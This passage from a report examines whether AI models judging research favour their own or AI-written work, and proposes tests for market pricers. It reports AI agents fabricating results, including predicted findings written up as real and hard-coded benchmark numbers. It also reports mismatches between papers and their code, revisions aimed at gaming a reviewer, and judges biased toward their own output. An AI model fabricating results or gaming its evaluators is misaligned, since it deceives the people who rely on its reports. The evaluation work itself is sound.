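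A judge whose verdicts change with the order of the answers could pick its own less than half the time without being biased against it. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, measured on pairs of equal answers by two other models. They designate one answer in each pair and record how often the judge picks it in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

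Overall, eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three did neither. Bias against a model's own answers also matters in a market, because a pricer that undervalues its own model's claims moves money away from good research, and a trader who knows about the bias can profit from it.

Subtracting the baseline does not remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Each pair enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. A judge that prefers long answers, and writes them, would pick its own answer far more often than that even if authorship had no effect on its choice. The 0.307 is therefore a mixture of self-preference and general preferences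 in unknown proportions.

It is also uncertain whether the matched answers are equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, about twice the margin that counts as equal. Three human experts gave the automatic method some support. They sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, with close calls deliberately over-represented, and agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs. But if both scoring models underrate a certain model, its answers will be better than the ones they are matched with, and the judge will look biased for preferring them. The study also tests two of Google's Gemma models while using Google's Gemini to score quality, so a preference for models from the same family could have affected which answers count as equal to Gemma's.

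Before interpreting a judge's bias, Yang and colleagues tested its competence on 100 pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better, and required it to get 80% right. Seven models failed. Of the thirteen that passed, six had a bias above 0.08, four were below −0.08 and three were in between, so competence did not guarantee neutrality. Surprisingly, the failures included two strong reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, which scored 55% and 51%, close to chance. The prompt asked for a single letter as the verdict, which may not have suited them. If a capable pricer fails such a check, an operator should examine the prompt before rejecting the model.

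The breakdown by type of task is too inconsistent to rely on. For example, the bias for Qwen3-235B-Thinking on text generation is 0.86 in one table and 0.336 in another.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A simple remedy would be to let the judge reason in writing before it decides, which Chen and colleagues found helped a great deal. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B picked its own wrong answer over a correct one 57% of the time without reasoning and 19% with it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 71% to 56%, and it was 35% for a version of the model trained to reason at length.

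Those figures don't control for the judge's general weakness on hard questions. With that control, Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results. On maths, reasoning raised the excess from about 9 to 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −3 to 18 for Qwen2.5-14B, though the figures without reasoning came from fewer than 30 losing answers each. On general knowledge, it lowered the excess for all five judges tested. The two studies suggest that reasoning mostly makes a judge better at spotting wrong answers, and that its effect on self-preference itself depends on the model and the task.

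Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes raised the bias slightly. They had more success with a prompt that makes the judge pick the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and then choose the answer that wins on most of them. This cut the bias of four strongly self-favouring models by 31.5% on average, and LongCat's by 70%.

### Running the test on research claims

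In all the studies above, the judges chose between two short answers that someone could grade immediately. A pricer reads a long paper, states a probability, and may wait years for the outcome. Most of the judges were also much weaker than the models that would price research in late 2026.

The closest evidence comes from forecasting. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5, propose changes to machine learning systems and predict how much each change would alter the score. Because the outcomes were known, the study could compare each model's error on its own ideas with the other four models' errors on the same ideas, allowing for each model's general optimism. Models were more optimistic about their own ideas by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08. This is good evidence against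 a large effect in this setting. But the experiments covered only eight small tasks, and the models predicted results from an idea, whereas a pricer in a replication market would read a finished paper that argues for its own conclusion.

Roytburg and colleagues' method also works with prices instead of votes. The operator takes claims known to have failed and compares what the pricer pays for its own with what it pays for other models' claims that failed for the same reason. In the running example, suppose model A pays 80 cents for its own flawed paper and 76 cents for an unrelated model's paper with the same flaw. Self-preference then accounts for 4 cents of the overpricing, and most of the rest comes from missing the flaw.

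Measuring whether a model favours its own output requires claims whose truth is already known. If a claim will not be settled for years, there are at least three substitutes for settlement, each with a different weakness.

The operator could use the 103 findings from the four pooled markets, which already have known replication results. Humans wrote those papers, so the operator would give several models the original data and have each write a paper on the finding. The replication result applies to every version. This tests whether a pricer favours its own write-up, but not whether it favours research questions and methods that it would have chosen. The pricer's training data may also include the replication result. To check, the operator can ask for the outcome without showing a paper, and drop any claim where the pricer can recall it. This is less of a risk for findings whose replications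 were done after the training data ends.

In a **planted-error test**, several models write up the same sound experiment, and an editor adds the same serious flaw to each paper, such as the double use of the judge in the running example. The operator can produce as many papers as the test needs, but how sure the operator can be that they are wrong depends on how well the editor understands the flaw. The editor should change as few words as possible, because a paper that another model has rewritten is not really the author's any more. The main weakness is that the author did not make the mistake itself, so a pricer that catches planted errors in its own papers might still accept the errors it makes naturally.

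**Formal proofs.** A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its own language. The operator could collect true statements with checked proofs and similar false statements with checked refutations. Each model would write an ordinary argument for every statement, and the pricer would estimate how likely each statement is to be true. No other substitute gives such certain answers. But empirical claims often fail because of noisy data, small samples or unreliable judges, which mathematics doesn't have, so a pricer could be neutral about proofs and still favour its own experimental papers.

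If no outcomes are available, the operator can compare pricers with each other. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for answers to medical questions, by comparing the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers more favourably than the outside judges did, even those whose answers rarely came first. In a market, the operator can calculate how much more a model pays than outside pricers for its own claims, then subtract how much more it pays for other authors' claims. Suppose model A pays an average of 70 cents for its own claims and 60 cents for other authors' claims, while outside pricers pay 62 and 57. Model A pays 8 cents more than they do for its own claims and 3 cents more for other authors' claims, which leaves 5 cents of apparent self-preference.

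Those 5 cents could also come from a mistaken belief that model A holds and the outside pricers don't. Model A would overprice any paper built on that belief, and its own papers are the most likely to be built on it. The comparison also can't reveal an error that all the pricers make, since the outsiders would overprice the paper too. The comparison is a reasonable way to monitor live claims between tests with known outcomes, but a poor replacement for those tests.

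In practice, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose a set of claims with known outcomes, preferably from more than one of the three sources, and write one contract rule for all of them.
2. Have the pricer's own model and at least two models from unrelated developers write a paper on each claim, using the same data and instructions.
3. Remove the authors' names. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. If the live market shows traders who wrote each paper, run the test again with names.
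4. Ask for a price on each paper in a separate session, so that the pricer can't compare versions, and repeat each request several times to average out random variation.
5. Check that the pricer pays clearly more for claims that held up than for claims that failed. If it doesn't, it is unfit for the job whatever its bias.
6. For the failed claims, subtract the price of the other models' papers from the price of the pricer's own paper on the same claim. Do the same separately for the claims that held up, because a pricer may undervalue its own good work.
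7. Report the average difference with a confidence interval. If the differences typically vary by about 20 cents from claim to claim, detecting a self-preference of 5 cents with 80% probability takes about 125 failed claims. With 20 claims, the margin of error would be about 9 cents either way, and a finding of "no significant bias" would mean very little.
8. Repeat the test whenever the pricer's model changes. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had almost no bias in the study by Yang and colleagues, while its successor DeepSeek-V3.2 had the second largest of the 20 models.

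## Finding out what the preference is for: own model, model family or AI writing

Suppose the test shows that model A pays 4 cents more for its own failed claims than for an unrelated model's. Several preferences could explain this gap, and they have different remedies. If model A favours only its own output, any other model can replace it as pricer. If it favours everything from its developer, the replacement has to come from another developer. If it reacts to the author's name on the paper, hiding the name is enough, and model A can remain the pricer.

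The test also can't detect a preference for AI writing that language models share. If model A has this preference, it overpays for both papers, and subtracting one price from the other hides the overpayment. A different model would probably have the same preference. An operator can detect it only by including human-written papers and human traders in the comparison.

### Reading a table of generators and pricers

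A table with one row per generator and one column per pricer can separate most of these causes. In this invented example, models A and B share a developer and model C has a different one. Each model and a team of human researchers wrote anonymous papers about the same failed claims, using the same data. The cells show average prices in cents.

| Author of the papers | Model A pays | Model B pays | Model C pays | Human traders pay |
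| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 66 | 59 | 58 | 46 |
| Model B | 57 | 56 | 52 | 40 |
| Model C | 57 | 53 | 61 | 43 |
| Humans | 46 | 42 | 44 | 42 |

A row effect is how much pricers in general pay for one generator's papers. For example, if model A writes more persuasively than model B, human traders and model C might both pay 6 cents more for model A's papers. A column effect is how generous a pricer is in general. Model A might, for instance, pay 2 cents more than model C for human-written papers, which neither model wrote.

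The diagonal shows the prices that models pay for their own papers. Model A pays 66 cents for its own papers, while model C pays 58 cents for them. Model A's generally higher prices account for 2 cents of this 8-cent difference, and the other 6 cents are its own-model premium. For model B's papers, model A pays 5 cents more than model C does. Subtracting the same 2 cents leaves a family premium of 3 cents.

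The shared preference appears between unrelated models. Model C pays 8 cents more for model B's papers than for human-written ones, while human traders pay 2 cents less. Model C therefore overvalues model B's papers by 10 cents relative to the human traders.

Replacing model A with model C as the pricer would cut the price of model A's papers from 66 cents to 58. Using human traders instead would cut it to 46 cents, which is still too high for claims that failed.

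A single column can't show how biased a pricer is, because the gap between what it pays for its own papers and what it pays for other models' papers also depends on how persuasive the papers are. Models A and B both have an own-model premium of 6 cents. Model A pays 66 cents for its own papers and an average of 57 for the other two models' papers, so it looks biased by 9 cents. Model B's papers are less persuasive, so it pays 56 cents for its own and an average of 56 for the others, and looks neutral. The test in the previous section has the same weakness, so an operator should have at least one unrelated pricer value the same papers and use its prices as a correction.

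### Recognising its own text

One early explanation for self-preference was that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on summaries of 2,000 news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model each compared their own summaries with ones by another model or a person. In one test they had to pick the better summary, and in another they had to pick the one they had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

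The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a narrow task. After training on summaries of 500 articles, both recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The better a version was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, fell on the same line. Judges slightly preferred the summaries written before fine-tuning, so the training had not simply made the models write better summaries.

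Panickssery and colleagues accept that this does not prove that recognition causes the preference, and they had no independent measure of which summaries were better. The lack of such a measure mattered, because when Roytburg and colleagues repeated this experiment and those of three other studies with their control group, the evidence for self-preference across the four became much weaker, though it did not disappear.

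A larger follow-up suggests that much of the apparent recognition is a judgement of quality. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. They asked each model which of two texts it had written and, separately, which was better. Models that preferred their own text more often also tended to recognise it more often. Depending on the task, differences in preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition. When the other text came from a much stronger model, judges identified their own text less often than chance, because they tended to claim the stronger model's text as theirs.

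Judges still seem to have some ability to recognise their own text. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each judge would recognise its own text against a generator of equal strength, and 21 of 23 came out above chance when choosing between two texts. They also trained three models to recognise their own text. This raised the rate at which those models preferred it by a median of 25 percentage points when they compared two texts, and 7 points when they judged texts one at a time. Recognition can therefore lead to preference, as the 2024 paper proposed, at least in models trained to do it.

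A pricer in a replication market would usually read one paper at a time, and recognition was weaker in that format. But a research paper is much longer than the texts in these experiments and may contain more clues to its author. Recognition is therefore possible, but it is a poor default explanation for an ordinary pricer's preference.

### Familiar wording

A model could favour its own text without recognising it, simply because it favours text that it finds predictable. Perplexity measures this. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) based on the text before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

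perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N)

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, but text from other sources can have low perplexity too.

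*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) uses 33,000 conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models tested as judges, although the 42.5% figure comes from just 278 comparisons.

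Wataoka and colleagues could calculate perplexity for six of the judges. Four of these favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. The same four treated their own answers much like equally predictable answers from other models. The researchers conclude that self-preference is fundamentally a preference for familiar text.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The analysis leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because its perplexities were not available. The six models it covers are small and date from 2023, and two of them do not fit the pattern. Predictable text may also be clearer, which would give a judge good reason to prefer it. The comparison with human votes only partly accounts for this.

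If familiarity drives prices, a paper's wording affects its price more than who did the research. A human researcher who asked model A to polish her manuscript would then get a higher price from model A for the same finding.

### The name on the paper

Chae and colleagues, who found that labels shift scores (see the previous section), designed their experiment to keep writing style from affecting the results. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, none of which the models had written. They then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

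Without labels, some models seemed to favour themselves. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was close to zero. This estimate excludes two judges whose scores barely distinguished between the selections, with at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion falling on two neighbouring scores. Including them gave an estimate of 0.18 points, which was no longer significant when the analysis allowed the effect to differ between judges.

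The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt labelled it as the judge's own than when the prompt credited another language model. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 AI-written research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, an "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24. It lowered the feasibility score by 0.12 and had no significant effect on expected effectiveness. Of these scores, expected effectiveness is the closest to what a pricer estimates, so labels may distort prices less than they distort overall ratings.

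Real model names may work differently from the phrase "another language model". *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that telling judges which model had written each medical answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. Hiding names is easy and still worth doing, but nearly all the self-preference in that study appeared without names.

### Models from the same family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference using judges that never scored their own output. The study used models of two sizes from each of four open-weight families. One judge per family compared the families' answers to 194 prompts, seeing every pair in both orders. If a judge's choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

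The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win. The last column shows the misleading single-judge comparison, calculated from the same results.

| Family | Wins with its own family's judge | Wins with the other three judges | Family preference | Own family minus other families, same judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
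| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

(Rounding explains the small mismatch for Llama.) The last column mostly reflects how good each family's answers are, so Qwen's judge looks heavily biased there and Yi's looks neutral. When the same answers go to different judges, Qwen and Yi show the same family preference.

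To check whether judges favored their own family's answers because those answers were better, the team asked people to compare 400 pairs without knowing which model wrote each answer. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, and adding their verdicts to the statistical model did not shrink the family effect. Answers from a judge's own family were also more predictable to that judge, with a perplexity of about 2, against about 4 for other families' answers. Adjusting for perplexity cut the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution against reading 61% as the share caused by familiarity, because something else could make a text both predictable and well liked. Still, this result supports the familiarity explanation better than the 2023 models did.

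The judges also changed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order was reversed. Treating those pairs as ties hides any preference in them, so the true effect could be larger. A pricer that reads one paper at a time avoids this order effect.

Other studies find less family preference. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compared judges on the same families' output. Gemma's and Llama's judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but Qwen's judge scored its own 2.8 points lower. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to control for differences in quality and found no significant family preference in any of three families. Most of these models are also much less capable than those that would price research today. Family preference is common enough to test for, but an operator can't assume that a given pricer has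 it or correct for it with a figure from another study.

### A taste that models share

In 2025, Laurito and colleagues published an experiment on what they called AI–AI bias. People and five language models described the same products, research papers and films. The five models then chose between a human description and a model-written one. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on the model choosing, while people chose them 36% of the time.

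Since the same five models wrote and chose, each kind of text gives a full generator-by-judge table. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used these tables to test whether models favoured their own descriptions more than their shared taste would explain. The measure is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of all the others. Every model appears equally often as author and as judge in both averages, so differences in persuasiveness and generosity cancel out. For the three models in the invented table, this gives 61 − 56 = 5 cents, slightly below the true premium of 6 because the family premium raises two of the other cells.

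The real tables show very little own-model premium:

- For products, models chose their own model's description 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time.
- For research abstracts, the figures were 60.5% and 61.5%.
- For films, they were 67.4% and 62.0%.

The combined premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin tested this by reassigning which judge counted as "self" for each generator in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these produced a premium at least as large as the real one, so chance could easily explain it. The design had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points but could not reliably detect one below about 3. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same developer, showed no sign of favouring each other, although a single pair is weak evidence.

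This is compatible with the family preference that Awuni and colleagues found. Their judges compared two AI-written answers, so a preference for AI writing cancelled out and smaller differences could show. In addition, Żatuchin looked for a premium on a model's own text rather than its family's, and an effect of 3 or 4 points would still fit the results.

Models' shared preference for model-written text may be weaker for research than for products. They chose the model-written abstract about 61% of the time, compared with 78% for product descriptions, and may sometimes have chosen the abstract because it was better. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the question bears on its business. The counts are public, so others can check the calculation.

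A table in Tan and colleagues (2024) points to a different answer. The study gave four models a question with two passages to draw on, one retrieved by search and one written by a model. Żatuchin applies the same calculation to this table and finds a premium of 15 points for a model's own passages and a similar premium for passages from the same family. But a passage a model writes to answer a question usually contains the answer it would give without the passage, so a preference for its own text can't be distinguished from a preference for text that matches its answer.

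A research paper is more like those passages than like a product description. The claim in model A's paper that the training method works comes from model A's own reasoning, and model A is likely to accept the same argument when it prices the claim. An own-model premium in a replication market could therefore come from shared reasoning, even if the pricer doesn't favor its own prose.

### When AI judges agree

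If every AI pricer overvalues AI-written papers, their prices will agree, and an operator may take that agreement as a sign that the prices are right. In the invented table, all three models price every AI-written paper above the human-written one. Only the last column shows that human traders disagree.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives a possible example from outside research pricing. The study gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour. Then 151 people and three LLM judges rated samples of the models' writing. On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Someone who checked the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would have concluded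 that it worked reasonably well.

The example is weak evidence that judges share a bias. It concerns one of five traits, and the difference between the two correlations is barely significant (p = 0.04), even without correcting for multiple tests. Contreras calls it "suggestive, not established". People and LLM judges also agreed fairly well on how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51 across the five traits. But agreement among LLM judges does not prove them right. Human traders are a better check, but they have tastes of their own, and when a claim's outcome is known, it should take precedence over both their judgment and the LLMs'.

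### From the pattern to the cause

To use this on a real market, the operator fills in the table using claims whose outcomes are known, with authors' names hidden. Three models are too few, because three judges can be matched with three generators in only six ways, so even a perfect diagonal pattern would arise by luck one time in six. Five models give 120 ways. Beyond that, adding models helps more than adding papers. Żatuchin estimates that a five-model table with 200 choices per cell has a 66% chance of detecting a 5-point premium. Raising the number of choices per cell to 3,000 increases that chance to 85%, while using eight models with 200 choices per cell increases it to 86%. At least two of the models should share a developer.

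| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One generator's papers fetch more from every pricer, including human traders | More persuasive papers | Changing the pricer won't help; check the prices against outcomes |
| One pricer pays more for everything | A generous pricer | Adjust its prices using settled claims |
| Only the diagonal is high | Preference for its own output | Stop models from pricing their own papers |
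| The diagonal and the same-developer cells are high | Family preference | Use a pricer from another developer |
| All the models pay extra for AI-written papers, and human traders don't | Shared taste for AI writing | Bring in human traders; another model won't help |
| The pattern appears only when pricers see the authors' names | Reaction to labels | Hide the names |

Several patterns can appear together, as they do in the invented table, so the operator should measure each one before choosing a remedy.

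If the diagonal or same-developer cells are high, one more test can separate the effect of wording from that of reasoning. The operator has an unrelated model rewrite model A's papers without changing their content, then has model A price them again. If the premium disappears, the wording caused it, and rewriting every paper in the same style before pricing should help. If the premium stays, the argument itself is probably the cause, and the operator needs a pricer that reasons differently. Wording and reasoning may well both contribute. In a review of earlier work, Żatuchin reports that Chen, Wang and colleagues cut self-preference by a third to a half when they rewrote both answers in one style.

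## Checking AI reviewers on whole research papers

The judges in the previous two sections mostly compared short texts. A pricer reads a whole paper, which can fail in more ways: the experiment may be too small to support the conclusion, the code may not do what the text describes, or the numbers may be invented. AI reviewers are the closest systems to such a pricer that researchers have tested at scale. Few of those tests include a later experiment to check the paper's main claim.

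Developers usually validate an AI reviewer by comparing its verdicts with a conference's decisions, as the AI Scientist's team did with its Automated Reviewer. Those decisions are noisy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Conferences also reward novelty, which is weak evidence of whether a claim will replicate. An AI reviewer can therefore match human decisions as well as another human would and still be a poor judge of claims.

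### AI-written papers against human-written ones

A more direct check is to give an AI reviewer both human-written and AI-written papers. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM-REVal* by simulating a conference. They took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each paper's keywords to a research agent built on DeepSeek models. The agent wrote its own paper on each topic. DeepSeek-R1 then played every role in the review. Three reviewers scored the paper, simulated authors replied, the reviewers scored it again, and an area chair added a final score. The simulation accepted a paper if the seven scores averaged at least 6 out of 10.

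The AI reviewer accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The average scores were much closer, at 6.21 and 5.94. Many papers scored near the acceptance threshold, so a small difference in scores produced a large difference in acceptances. A market has no such threshold, so the gap in average scores is the better guide to what might happen to prices.

The AI papers contained no real results. Running the experiments would have taken too long, so the agent predicted what they would show and wrote up its predictions as findings. The reviewer saw only the text of the papers and accepted nearly four in five of them.

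The AI papers might still have had better ideas or clearer writing. To check, Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps in favour of the AI paper. Two annotators read each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 of their 30 verdicts (56.7%) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3%), with three ties. The sample is too small to establish that the human papers were better, but the annotators clearly disagreed with the AI reviewer, which had preferred the AI paper in all 15 pairs. The team had also removed figures and appendices from the human papers to hide their origin, which probably made those papers look worse.

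However, these pairs had the most extreme scores, so the reviewer was most likely to be wrong about them. The check can't show how much of the overall gap between 78% and 49% was undeserved.

Family preference doesn't seem to be the main reason the AI papers scored higher, although DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed them. On three of the ten topics, Li and colleagues repeated the scoring with reviewers from other developers. DeepSeek-R1 scored the AI papers 0.26 points higher than the human ones, GPT-4o 0.18 higher, and a small Gemini 2.5 model 0.35 higher. This looks more like the general preference for AI writing described in the previous section.

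Wording alone can produce a gap of that size. When an LLM polished 40% of the text in a set of human-written papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Some of that increase may be fair credit for clearer prose, but the evidence for the papers' claims had not changed.

The simulation also shows what happens when authors can consult the reviewer. The research agent revised its 22 rejected papers using DeepSeek-R1's comments, and DeepSeek-R1 then raised their average score from 5.79 to 6.09. Other models scored the same two versions:

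| Reviewer | Original papers | Revised papers | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.79 | 6.09 | +0.30 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | +0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

The other three reviewers' scores rose by about 0.10 on average, a third of the rise in DeepSeek-R1's. This is probably because the revisions addressed DeepSeek-R1's specific criticisms, and because papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher on a second reading even if nobody changes them. Some of the improvement was real, since two of the researchers agreed that the revisions had improved 81 of the 174 issues that rewriting could fix. But after two rounds of revision, the simulation had accepted every AI paper even though nobody had run an experiment.

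A generator with access to the market's pricer could raise the prices of its claims in the same way. The operator can't easily prevent this if the pricer is a public model, but a second pricer from another developer would show whether a revision raised only the first pricer's price.

Li and colleagues also report a bias against some human papers. Human-written papers with more words such as "risk", "bias" and "failure" in the abstract tended to score lower, and about 5% of the human papers were still below the threshold after five revisions. Human reviewers at ICLR had given those papers middling scores, and one had been accepted at the 2024 conference. If this holds generally, a market would underprice claims that a method fails or is unsafe. However, the evidence is a keyword count and a handful of papers, and the next study found that AI reviewers treated negative results generously.

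Agents4Science, the conference with AI authors and AI reviewers, doesn't provide a cleaner comparison, because it had no human-written papers as a baseline. Its human experts also saw only papers with high AI scores, and papers selected for high scores usually get lower scores from any second group of reviewers. A gap between the AI and human scores would therefore not by itself show that the AI reviewers were too generous to AI authors.

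### Crossing reviewers with authors

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, provide something close to the table of generators and pricers from the previous section. They had Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5) each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in total. Each agent then reviewed all 117 papers on a scale from 0 to 10. The reviewers could read, but not change, the manuscript, code, logs and result files.

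| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Most of the variation comes from how strict each reviewer is. On the same papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave 5.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mostly from reviewers being strict or lenient across all papers, not from agents favouring themselves.

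That is right about the relative sizes, but the table contains a hint of self-preference. The agents' scores for their own papers, on the diagonal, average 4.5, and the other six scores average 4.0. The agents therefore scored their own papers about half a point higher than the reviewers' strictness and the papers' general quality would predict, but three agents are too few to rule out luck.

Codex accounts for most of that half point. It scored its own papers 1.0 above Claude Code's, while Kimi Code, which wrote neither set, scored Claude Code's papers 0.5 higher. Codex's preference may be justified, because two members of the team inspected every paper by hand and found reported numbers or settings that didn't match the code and outputs in 5% of Codex's papers and 31% of Claude Code's. Reviewers were instructed to reject papers for such mismatches, so one who followed the instructions strictly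 would have preferred Codex's papers whoever wrote them. Zhang and colleagues have released all the reviews and inspection results, so someone could settle whether Codex favored its papers because it wrote them by repeating the comparison on papers that passed the inspection.

Kimi Code, by contrast, gave its own papers its lowest scores, and the other two reviewers also ranked those papers last. Kimi Code scored them 0.7 below Codex's papers, where Claude Code scored them 0.8 below, and 1.2 below Claude Code's papers, where Codex scored them 1.0 below. Kimi Code therefore seems to have recognised its own papers' weakness about as well as the others did, although it scored every system's papers too high.

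Strictness is the easier problem for a market, because the operator can correct for it once enough claims have settled. Until then, the choice of pricer could affect a claim's price far more than who wrote the paper. If the operator compares prices from different pricers without correcting for strictness, the differences will mostly reflect how strict each pricer is.

### What the manuscript hides

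The same study shows that review scores depend heavily on what the reviewer can see. Zhang and colleagues also submitted the 117 papers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool that reads only the manuscript. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, compared with 5.59 for 100 papers that ICLR had accepted and 5.34 for 100 that it had rejected. On average, Claude Code's papers therefore scored about as well as those by human researchers.

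However, the tool's scores barely distinguish good papers from bad ones. ICLR's reviewers scored the accepted papers 1.52 points above the rejected ones, while the tool scored them only 0.25 points higher. Some of that difference arises because ICLR used the human scores in deciding which papers to accept. The tool's written recommendations were also less favourable to the AI papers than its scores. The team read the recommendations and found that they amounted to acceptance for 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted, 52% of those it had rejected and 41% of Claude Code's. So this AI reviewer did not favour AI-written papers in its recommendations, unlike the reviewer in *LLM-REVal*.

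The three agents that could open the files gave lower scores on average. Scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.86 for Kimi Code's and 0.42 for Codex's. Access to the files may not account for the whole drop, because the reviewers had changed too. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, the average would have gone up. A fair test would have the same agent score each paper with and without the files.

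The change in the ranking is harder to explain by strictness, since the same three agents reviewed everything. Claude Code's papers led Codex's by half a point when the agents saw only the manuscript, but by just 0.09 when they could also see the files. The smaller lead fits the human inspection, which found far fewer mismatches in Codex's work.

A Kimi Code paper on privacy in machine learning received 5.3 from the Stanford tool, about the average for a rejected human paper, but 0 from all three agents with access to the files. Under the guidelines, a 0 means that the work is trivial, wrong or fabricated. In another Kimi Code paper, the inspectors found that the code contained hard-coded benchmark figures and produced "results" by sampling around them. The paper's tables matched those figures almost exactly, but a pricer reading only the text could not have known where the numbers came from.

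Access to the files helps only if the pricer acts on what they contain. By the team's count, 77% of Kimi Code's papers had numbers or settings that did not match the files, yet Kimi Code still gave them an average score of 5.0. The AI reviewers, with and without access, also gave authors credit for honesty about negative results. Zhang and colleagues believe human reviewers would not count this as a strength. Traders in a replication market might agree with the AI reviewers, because an honest negative result can replicate as well as a positive one.

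In the running example, the files would show the training methods that the paper leaves out. An operator should therefore make generators publish their logs with the paper, and keep the originals where the generator can't edit them. The human inspection was not a fully independent check, because the inspectors could see the AI reviews. But comparing a table with a results file requires less judgment than scoring a paper.

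### Planting errors

Scores can show what a reviewer missed only if someone already knows the paper's errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types: wrong mathematics, wrong numbers, misreported citations, and general problems such as a conclusion that contradicts the abstract. Each type ranged from subtle to blatant. A subtle mathematical error might be a flipped sign in a minor term, and a blatant one an equation whose units make no sense.

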